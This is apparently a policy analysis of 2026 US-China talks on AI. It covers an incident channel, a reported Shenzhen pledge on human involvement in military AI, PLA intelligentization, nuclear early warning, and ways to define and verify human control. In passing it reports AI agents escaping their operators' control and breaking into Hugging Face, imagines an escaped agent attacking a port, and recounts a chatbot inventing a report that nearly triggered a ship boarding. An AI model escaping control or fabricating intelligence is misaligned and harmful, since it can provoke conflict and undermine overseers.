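| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and Trump told the UN General Assembly that all US government documents would use it. He said Xi "seemed to like" the term, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The White House reported that both sides had agreed to use it, but China kept "AI" in its text.

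This is probably only a difference in vocabulary, but it could matter if the two governments disagreed about what the channel covers. An American official could argue that an accident involving an ordinary program was not a "super intelligence" incident. That argument would be harder to make under China's wording.

The passages on AI are also very short. They don't mention weapons or human control, and they don't require either government to limit, test or withdraw any system. In a separate paragraph, China reported that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments have not said whether they would use that arrangement or the AI channel to discuss a military accident caused by AI.

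Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a fuller Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. He also said that "fairness", one of the principles on which the two countries were to build their relationship, included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". China had asked all countries in 2021 not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, so Wang was reading an old Chinese request into a phrase that Trump had accepted. There is no sign that Trump accepted Wang's definition, and he had told reporters earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

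The agreement is slightly at odds with China's preference for global rules. On 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested to the Chinese Foreign Ministry that the new arrangement reflected the American approach of favouring limited talks on safety and warnings between particular parties, and asked whether China was changing its position, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that talks with Washington were also a path towards "AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

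Guo's answer is reasonable up to a point, since two countries can warn each other about accidents without making rules for anyone else. But in October Wang called for broader talks, saying the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Guo's answer would be harder to reconcile with two countries drafting rules for everyone.

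### What the incident channel is meant to carry

Bessent gave the clearest description of the channel's purpose the day after the New York talks. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he told CNBC that he wanted the two governments to reach a common understanding of the main AI risks. His examples were non-state actors, including those who carry out cyberattacks, and AI agents that escape their operators' control. He also mentioned that in July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but he did not cite any military systems as examples.

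Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a similar test and began breaking into a Chinese port's computers. Chinese technicians would see an attack coming from the United States and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. The channel would let an American official tell a Chinese counterpart that the attack was an accident, which company was responsible, and how the company was trying to stop the agent. If the message arrived quickly and China believed it, China would have less reason to retaliate.

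The company would first have to notice the escape and tell its government. An official would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, know whom to contact in Beijing and reach them in time. The Chinese recipient would have to pass the warning to the people defending the port. China would also have to consider whether the warning was true, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

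The governments have not published rules for any of this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that the kind of notification each side would give is unclear.

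The lack of a threshold is probably the most serious gap. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many alerts about minor failures that they may overlook an important one. If it is too high, or if each side sets its own, a government can keep quiet about an embarrassing accident and still claim to have complied. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

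A reported near miss earlier in 2026 shows how hard it would be to apply the channel to military AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology news site, recounts a CNN story of 18 September based on four sources. During the conflict with Iran in the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine information on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson was not aware of the matter.

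The commentary suggests that this incident led to the channel, since officials met in New York two days after CNN published the story. The timing is weak evidence because Reuters had already reported the planned AI talks in July. Neither government has publicly linked the incident to the channel. But American officials may have known about the near miss for months, so it could have influenced them before the public heard of it.

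The United States also probably would not have used the channel. It would have had to tell China that American troops had almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. The incident involved AI, a foreign country and a real risk of violence, so it should count as serious under any sensible threshold. But governments will be reluctant to report a mistake they have hidden, and the published agreement does not require them to.

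### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement very important and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

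Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, since it would cover military AI. But Xi used almost the same words about AI in general at the Shanghai conference in July and in Washington in September. The account presents the statement as Xi's view of what the countries should do, and does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them.

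Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This was still a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. On the same day, however, he said he would not allow strong regulation intended to hold the technology back.

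Bessent's report is plausible, because Xi would have conceded little by agreeing. China already says publicly that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control, a stronger demand than human involvement. China may have left the agreement out of its account because it considered Xi's general sentence sufficient. Alternatively, the leaders may have had a loose conversation about keeping humans in charge, which Bessent made sound more definite than it was.

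The Shenzhen claim comes from a finance minister's television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons in November 2024. Until China repeats the Shenzhen claim, other governments cannot easily hold China to it.

### How the Shenzhen wording compares with the 2024 statement

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The reported Shenzhen agreement covers many more decisions, but the number depends on which of Bessent's phrases one uses. "Any military decisions" includes almost everything an army does, while "major military actions" covers only large operations. The table applies each version to some examples.

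| Decision | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, "any military decisions" | Shenzhen, "major military actions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear strike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judging whether a missile warning is real | No | Yes, if software's assessment counts as a decision | No, since an assessment is not an action |
| Raising the alert level of nuclear forces | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Starting a large bombing campaign | No | Yes | Yes |
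| Boarding a foreign cargo ship | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Letting a drone choose and attack one radar | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Ordering spare engine parts | No | Yes, if taken literally | No |

Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned nuclear weapons in this context, although a nuclear strike is a major military action. In the reported remarks from Shenzhen, nuclear weapons came up only when Trump said that both countries wanted to stop Iran from acquiring them. The Lima sentence therefore remains the only one in which American and Chinese leaders have mentioned nuclear weapons and AI together.

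The Shenzhen wording is broader than Lima's but requires less. In Lima the leaders spoke of human "control", while Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". An officer who approves a target two seconds after software recommends it is involved in the decision but arguably doesn't control it. Bessent also referred to military decisions that SI "makes", which suggests that software could make the decision as long as a person took part somehow.

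The cargo ship incident illustrates the difference. People were involved throughout. An analyst used the chatbot, commanders ordered the operation and troops prepared to carry it out. If the troops had boarded the ship, the United States would still have met the standard that Bessent described. A senior analyst with enough authority to be heard prevented the mistake by checking the evidence.

The reported agreement would probably not stop either country from using autonomous weapons, which Pentagon policy allows. If "involved" means that a person must approve every attack, the United States would have to change that policy, and Bessent gave no indication that it would. If a commander's decision to launch the weapon is enough, both countries can continue much as before. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that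 neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

### Have the dialogue and the channel begun work?

Bessent says the dialogue has begun. Sputnik reported that he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the two countries had started a new round of talks on AI. Both September texts had promised a "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted an earlier conversation, most likely the one in New York, as the first.

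The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". China's summary of the September agreement did not include those topics. As of 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks.

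It is unclear whether that session took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that is not the same as specialists comparing test methods. Xinhua mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel in its account of the meeting, but it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI.

The channel appears to be further behind. In late September, Huxiu described it as still a concept, with no agreement on who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing it. The accounts of Shenzhen do not show that anyone has sent an alert, tested the connection or named the offices at either end.

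### Useful first steps, or no restraint at all?

The case for the agreements is that they could prevent misunderstandings while requiring little of either government. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the September summit but reported that analysts valued the working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating. Officials who already know each other will find it easier to talk during an emergency. Either government can warn the other that one of its best models has escaped without trusting the other's intentions or revealing how the model works.

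Supporters can also point to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which gave their leaders a faster way to communicate in a crisis, although it did not remove any missiles. An AI channel could be similarly useful without limiting AI. The comparison is imperfect because an AI incident will be much harder to recognise than a nuclear launch was. Cold War weapons also belonged to governments, whereas the first people to know about an AI accident may work for a private company.

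Some doubt that the two countries will accept any meaningful limit. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Neither government has agreed to slow development of any AI model or give up any weapon.

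Their conduct around the Shenzhen meeting supports this view. Three days beforehand, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers could rent. When Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A week earlier, a China Daily editorial had supported the AI dialogue but called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China.

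Each side also suspects that warnings about AI are a trick to benefit the other. In September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI and argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Both governments softened their language before the summit, but officials who receive an alert through the new channel may well remember those suspicions.

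The sceptics are right that the published agreements impose no restraints. This matters little for the incident channel, which is meant to pass on warnings, but much more for the Shenzhen claim, because a promise about military decisions is supposed to change what armed forces do. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If China published Bessent's sentence in its own account of that meeting, it would at least be clear that both governments had agreed to it.

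## Does military practice match what China says?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is developing AI for most of the steps between finding a target and striking it. China is also building a warning system that could let it fire nuclear weapons before an enemy's missiles land. China has made few specific promises on AI, so neither programme clearly breaks one, but both could weaken the human control that China says it wants. No public source shows whether China already uses AI in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

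### Intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for warfare organised around AI. In 2020 Xi summed up military modernisation as mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentization, according to a study for the American research organisation RAND, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). Mechanisation gives the forces enough modern weapons. Informatisation connects those weapons and turns what they detect into data. Intelligentization uses AI to manage this data, automate some weapons and speed up decisions. Xi wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century.

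Chinese analysts hope that AI will allow the PLA to "overtake on a curve", according to Yuan (2026) in *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. They think a rival's head start matters less when technology changes, as it does at a bend in the road.

Much of the PLA's writing on AI is about completing the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, before an enemy can react. In January 2025 two writers from an air-defence brigade in eastern China described a system that would work rather like a taxi app. Commanders would issue a live list of targets rather than decide in advance which weapon should hit each one. Software would then compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain "autonomously".

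Officers would presumably still approve the list and might be able to stop the strikes, which could be enough to pass the test for "acceptable" autonomous weapons that China proposed in 2022. But this arrangement would be much harder to reconcile with the Defence Ministry's March 2026 complaint about giving algorithms power over life and death.

PLA researchers are working on reconnaissance software that spots small objects from drones, recognises how an enemy radar is operating and sharpens underwater images. Four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University studied how to predict what an uncrewed aircraft is about to do, so that defenders don't waste missiles on a decoy. Researchers working on targeting study how to plan a missile's route and guide it near the target. Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan military district, imagines cheap uncrewed vehicles that divide tasks among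 themselves and overwhelm an enemy's defences.

The PLA also doubts its own officers' abilities. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or cope with surprises. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may turn to advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. That would weaken human control, because an officer who can't judge a situation alone is unlikely to notice when the software's assessment is wrong.

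PLA writers worry that they have too little realistic data, that models will invent facts, and that commanders will end up in "information cocoons", seeing only what the software shows them. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that because a model cannot take responsibility for an action, its users must understand its limits and make clear who is accountable. His argument is close to what Chinese diplomats say at the UN.

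In their RAND study, which relied heavily on technical journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or AI acting beyond human control. Yuan cites many Chinese articles on how AI could lead to nuclear escalation, some of them in military publications. The choice of journals probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the PLA may discuss such risks in secret or leave them to civilian researchers. But it would be worrying if the engineers who build these systems rarely read research on their dangers.

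### Writings, purchases, tests and weapons in service

An article about an AI weapon is much weaker evidence than a contract for one, and a contract doesn't show that the weapon works. The table separates the kinds of evidence about the PLA.

| Evidence | Chinese example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writings | Software that assigns weapons to targets | What some officers want | Whether anyone is building it |
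| Purchases | A 2020 order for software to analyse geographical data | What a unit tried to buy | Whether the software arrived, worked and reached other units |
| Tests | One operator controlling more than 200 drones | What the PLA can do in conditions it chose | Whether the drones could cope with jamming and an enemy |
| Systems in service | AI that helps manage military warehouses | That units use AI in daily work | How well it works, and anything about weapons |

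The RAND study mainly examines published writing. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 academic journals. They added journals as they went, sometimes had only abstracts, and could not tell which articles had influenced the PLA. Their study is a good guide to what PLA researchers are working on, but it offers little evidence of what PLA units can do.

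The study found the least evidence of AI in the uses closest to combat. PLA publications discussed using AI to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, or to make many machines cooperate, but only as concepts. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of "concrete applications or publicized outcomes" in either area, but many reports of AI in logistics.

The swarm test in the table appeared on Chinese state television in January 2026, after the period the study reviewed. The PLA has also released footage of its GJ-11 combat drone flying with a crewed fighter, and it displayed uncrewed "intelligent" forces at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. These displays are better evidence than articles because they show machines that exist. But viewers cannot tell from a parade how autonomous a drone is.

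The most detailed survey of AI in nuclear forces is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It draws on official documents, technical papers, news reports and company publicity. The United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear weapons, China is a distant second, and Indian officials mostly refuse to discuss the subject. A longer list of American systems may therefore reflect greater openness as much as greater use of AI.

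Many of Saalman's Chinese examples describe possible uses of AI. The H-6N, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons, "may have some level of AI inclusion", and AI "would" help the DF-26 missile hit moving ships. The survey's executive summary overstates both examples by presenting them as things China has already done.

In 2022 China reportedly equipped its Jilin-1 satellite with AI that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision, and another AI-equipped satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier. At that precision, about one in twenty of Jilin-1's identifications would be wrong. Jilin-1 is a commercial satellite, so the result does not show what the PLA's own satellites can do.

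Saalman's evidence on purchases comes mostly from *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of PLA contracts by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University. In 2020 the PLA and state aerospace institutes ordered parts for drone swarms, underwater vehicles and software for analysing satellite images. These orders predate ChatGPT, so they show little about how the PLA uses current models. Public contracts presumably also omit the most secret work.

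Yuan cites a newer Georgetown study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026. According to Yuan, the PLA is putting more effort into software that supports commanders' decisions, selects targets at sea, in the air and in space, and tracks moving objects. Many of these projects are meant to narrow the gap with the American military. The study's title suggests that these are systems the PLA wants and may not yet have.

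The Pentagon's annual report on China draws on secret intelligence, so it can describe weapons that outside researchers would miss. But readers cannot check most of its claims, and the Pentagon has an interest in how dangerous China looks. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the edition of 23 December 2025 is shorter than earlier ones because it focuses on new information. The Pentagon may therefore still stand by older claims that this edition omits.

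### Early warning and a larger arsenal

According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, the Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from just over 200 operational nuclear warheads in 2020 to just over 600 by the end of 2024. That is about 100 more a year. Production has slowed, but the Pentagon still expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

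*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads, with more in production. From that total, China would have to add about 90 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, almost as many as in its fastest recent years. The small difference between this figure and the Pentagon's might reflect a pause in growth, or only the uncertainty in both estimates.

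How quickly China plans to use its nuclear weapons matters more for human control than how many it has. The Pentagon reports that China is working on an "early-warning counterstrike" posture. The Washington Times (2025) describes this as developing launch-on-warning capabilities, though China has not officially said that it would launch on warning.

Peter Wood, Alex Stone and Thomas Corbett studied China's nuclear command structure in 2024 for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Saalman reports that they think a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command used in conventional campaigns. This would be quick and would keep authority at the top, but it would also leave fewer officers who could question a mistaken order.

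The same researchers describe a growing network of warning satellites and radars, including radars designed to detect low-flying cruise missiles. More kinds of sensor could make China safer, because officers could check one sensor's readings against another's. The sensors also produce more data than people can read in a few minutes, which gives the PLA a strong reason to use AI.

### How a shorter decision time weakens control

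If China plans to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, its leaders do not have to decide during the thirty minutes an enemy missile might take to arrive. They can wait for a nuclear explosion on Chinese soil, the best possible evidence that the attack is real. If their command system survives, they may then have hours to decide what to do.

If China plans to launch on warning, its leaders must act on sensor data alone. Officers might need five minutes to detect the missile and work out its course, five more to brief the leaders, and ten to send the order and launch. If the missile took thirty minutes to arrive, the leaders would have ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in fifteen, which would leave them no time unless software took over some of the earlier work.

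A person would still give the order, but leaders control a decision only if they can doubt what their officers tell them, ask for other evidence and choose to wait. In ten minutes they could do little more than accept or reject an assessment that software had already produced. Rejecting it would feel dangerous, because if the attack were real they might lose the missiles they needed to retaliate.

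Yet rejecting the warning would often be right. Software that correctly judged whether China was under nuclear attack on 9,999 days out of 10,000 would still raise a false alarm about once every 27 years. No country has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so most of the software's alarms would probably be false. A leader would need time, and someone willing to explain this, to see why 99.99 per cent accuracy was not a good reason to launch.

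AI could also give leaders more time. Zhang Dongdong, of Dalian Maritime University, argued in 2022 that it could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. If software cut the first step from five minutes to one, leaders would gain four minutes. But they would lose that time if the armed forces used it to plan for a faster launch, or if their rival developed faster weapons in response.

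Many Chinese analysts share these concerns. Yuan finds that they have relatively little trust in AI for NC3 and emphasise human intervention, partly because AI could leave leaders less time and lead them to misjudge an attack. But these scholars' views do not show how the PLA has designed its warning system.

China's weapons can shorten decision times in Washington too. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon report, China has fielded a conventionally armed version of the DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. American officers who detected one might have only minutes to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

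### What nobody outside China can show

Chinese researchers have worked on AI that would be useful in nuclear command, but there is no public evidence that China has deployed it there. For example, the Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly studied how AI could predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. A warning centre could use such software.

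Other evidence is easy to misread. In November 2020 the PLA reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning platform" for cyber threats, not missiles, from the company EverSec. Saalman writes that AI "would ostensibly" help China's missile force sift data, which is a reasonable expectation but not a finding. Yuan says public information about AI in China's nuclear forces is "hard to come by".

China may well use AI in the intelligence systems that feed its nuclear command, since Sethi found this to be common among nuclear-armed states, but there is no public proof. Outsiders also don't know how many minutes Chinese leaders would have to respond to a warning of attack, or whether officers must confirm the warning with a second kind of sensor. They also don't know whether the PLA has turned the Lima statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons into an instruction for its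 staff.

Saalman suggests that China's position may be shifting, because its November 2025 white paper called for human control of "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. A shift now seems less likely, because China repeated the Lima sentence in its April 2026 national report, though this does not show what the PLA does in practice.

### American practice

Public evidence suggests that the United States has gone further than China in using AI in war. Yuan cites the 2026 American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which killed much of the country's leadership in the first hours, as an example of how deeply armed forces have integrated AI. The technology can process large amounts of data and help select targets in a fast-moving war. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no comparable record of how it behaves in one.

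The wartime use of AI does not show that the United States broke its own rules, because American policy requires only "appropriate" human judgement and the public does not know how long officers spent checking each target in Iran. The reported near miss with a Chinese cargo ship is more troubling, because a person caught the chatbot's mistake only at the last moment.

American tests are also well advanced. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an F-16 flown by AI, which came within 1,000 feet of a crewed fighter in a mock dogfight. That December, the Pentagon announced four pilot projects with the most advanced commercial AI models, for uses including command and control.

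American officials are unusually open about wanting AI in their nuclear systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that there were opportunities to bring AI into "the nuclear systems architecture". He also promised that AI would remain subordinate to people, with a human "in the loop". Saalman found no explicit mention of AI being used in the current Trident and Minuteman missiles, but found signs that the B-52 bomber uses it for tasks such as maintenance and communications.

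In 2022 the United States promised human control over actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, and Cotton wanted AI to help inform decisions. The two are compatible if officers check what the software produces. Similar work by China would be easier to reconcile with its promises, because China promised less. The Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is unclear how firmly it stands by the 2022 wording, though Saalman notes that the administration has not explicitly overturned it.

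The Pentagon's dispute with AI companies in early 2026 was about who sets limits on the military's use of AI. The Pentagon wanted to use commercial models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the military, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company decide. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep the company's products out of military work, and Anthropic sued.

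The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not companies, should make military policy. But it was demanding the freedom to do something it said it did not want to do. The demand did not break an American promise, since American policy already permits autonomous weapons that pass a review, but it did show how much those promises allow.

China has its own double standard on companies and military AI. In February 2025, a PLA social media account attacked Google for loosening its restrictions on military AI and warned of "immeasurable risks to the world". By March, the PLA was reportedly using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support. That use was fairly harmless, but China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, and a Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic to publicly refuse military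 uses of its technology.

### Is China's diplomacy a cover for its build-up?

Critics argue that China talks about restraint to slow its rivals and improve its image while the PLA arms as fast as it can. Some evidence supports this. China asks other countries not to seek absolute military advantage, but Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that intelligentization should create "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. Yuan also cites analysts who believe Beijing wants to keep as much flexibility as possible in military AI.

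Fu's article is not government policy, and American officials also talk about staying ahead. But an army that tries to get a generation ahead of its rivals seems to be seeking the kind of advantage that Chinese diplomats condemn.

The best reply is that countries often arm and seek limits at the same time. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and missile launchers while both were working on missiles with several warheads. A country that is behind has a particularly good reason to want limits, and it may keep building because it can't be sure of getting them. China has also been fairly open about doing both. It called for restraint and announced further intelligentization in the same speech at A Coruña.

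China's fears about American AI are plausible too. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng pointed out that AI could cause trouble just by making retaliation look doubtful, even if it couldn't find every mobile missile launcher. They also warned that an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI. A government that believed this could sincerely want limits on military AI and still build more missiles and better radars.

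The evidence suggests that the limits China has proposed would barely constrain the PLA. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would probably cover no weapon in service, and the country abstained when the UN voted to demand human control over all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The evidence does not show that China's diplomacy is deliberately deceptive, which would require knowing what its leaders intend.

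China would give better evidence that its proposals are sincere if it accepted a limit that stopped the PLA from doing something it wanted to do. For example, it could agree that software alone must never raise the alert level of its nuclear forces, even if this slowed its response. A government that only wanted to deflect criticism would have little reason to accept such a limit. More warheads or speeches would not settle the question, because both those who believe China is sincere and those who doubt it expect them.

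The PLA's own purchases and training would also be good evidence, because it does not write tenders mainly for foreign diplomats. China's statements about human control would be more believable if the PLA regularly required drone swarms to have a working stop command, or trained officers to overrule software and rewarded them for doing it well. The critics would have a much stronger case if it fielded swarms that nobody could stop, or told commanders to follow the software unless they could prove it wrong.

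China has enforced at least one limit on military technology. A May 2025 white paper says China has banned the export of all civilian drones for military purposes. But that rule restricts foreign buyers and Chinese companies, and does not limit what the PLA can buy.

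## How could a commitment to human control be made specific and checked?

China and the United States could make their nuclear pledge more specific by agreeing on which steps people must carry out, how much time they need and what software may never do. Checking whether either side complied would be much harder. None of the main expert proposals of 2025 and 2026 would let one government inspect the other's nuclear software. Most would limit actions the other side might notice, or help officials talk when something goes wrong.

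### Why the pledge is hard to check

Arms control inspectors have mostly counted physical objects. A missile silo takes months to build and is visible from space, so a government that secretly builds an extra one runs a real risk of discovery. But software that ranks nuclear options can run on an ordinary-looking computer in a bunker closed to foreigners.

Suppose China invited American engineers into a command centre to show that no language model was advising its officers. Chinese technicians could remove a model before the visit and reinstall it afterwards. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program, could reveal whether anyone had changed it since the visit. But the engineers would still need to know what the program did and whether the officers used a different one. To find out, they would have to study one of China's most secret systems, and what they learned would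 help the United States attack it.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, described a related "double-distinguishability problem" in his November 2025 reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The same hacking software may sit on civilian and military networks, and outsiders can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't.

Human control also depends partly on how people behave. In the same exchange, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that the human role is often only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". An inspector could confirm that a launch console has a button for an officer to press without knowing whether the officer would dare to refuse. Records of exercises would be better evidence, especially if they showed how often officers overruled the software. Sun suggests logging cases in which a military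 system behaves very differently than expected. Neither army is likely to share such logs with the other, because they would reveal when its systems fail.

Most experts therefore propose confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She counts the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 among them because neither includes verification or enforcement.

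### Agreeing on what control means

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Its American glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has been expanded twice. It now defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which includes cases where governments have little confidence that they can tell whether the other side is escalating on purpose. Separate American and Chinese glossaries help each side see where they disagree, but don't resolve the disagreements.

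In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published their own proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang wants the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control". Otherwise each could use the same words to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

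A useful definition would have to be more concrete than anything the two governments have published. They could agree, for example, that an officer controls an assessment only if he can see the sensor data behind it, has at least three minutes to study it and may reject it without asking a superior. Each side would have to disclose what it requires of its officers, though not how its software works. Even disclosing these requirements could be sensitive, because a minimum review time gives some idea of how fast a country plans to launch.

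The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* in May 2026. In it, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler recommended moving talks on nuclear AI to the working level, where experts could settle what the pledge means in practice. They also wanted the talks to cover conventional weapons. Sun is more cautious. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, he advises China and the United States to build on what they have already agreed in principle and not to rush into detailed military talks.

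A definition of human control written without the people who run nuclear forces would probably be too vague to use, because they know best how long an officer has to check a warning. Sun may still be right about what Beijing will accept.

### Barring AI from particular functions

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic, partly because AI could make these systems safer. He suggests breaking nuclear operations into steps, identifying the risks at each step and agreeing on red lines. Su and colleagues recommend a similar review. Governments would first identify the features of AI that they find destabilising, then check each command function for them. For instance, a model that nobody can explain might be acceptable for predicting which cable will fail but not for judging whether a missile attack is real.

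Jiang's red lines are narrower. He would forbid AI from independently deciding whether to use nuclear weapons or independently attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare networks.

These experts have not published a full list of barred functions, but a short one could prohibit software from sending a launch order without a code entered by a person, or from raising the alert level by itself. It could also prohibit governments from treating software's output as the only evidence of an attack. The list could still allow AI to guard networks against hackers. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is already introducing AI for this purpose in its NC3.

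Advising leaders would be the hardest function to agree on. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) cites a study from King's College London in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. That is a good reason to keep such models from advising leaders, but governments may not want to give up software that can summarise a thousand intelligence reports in a minute.

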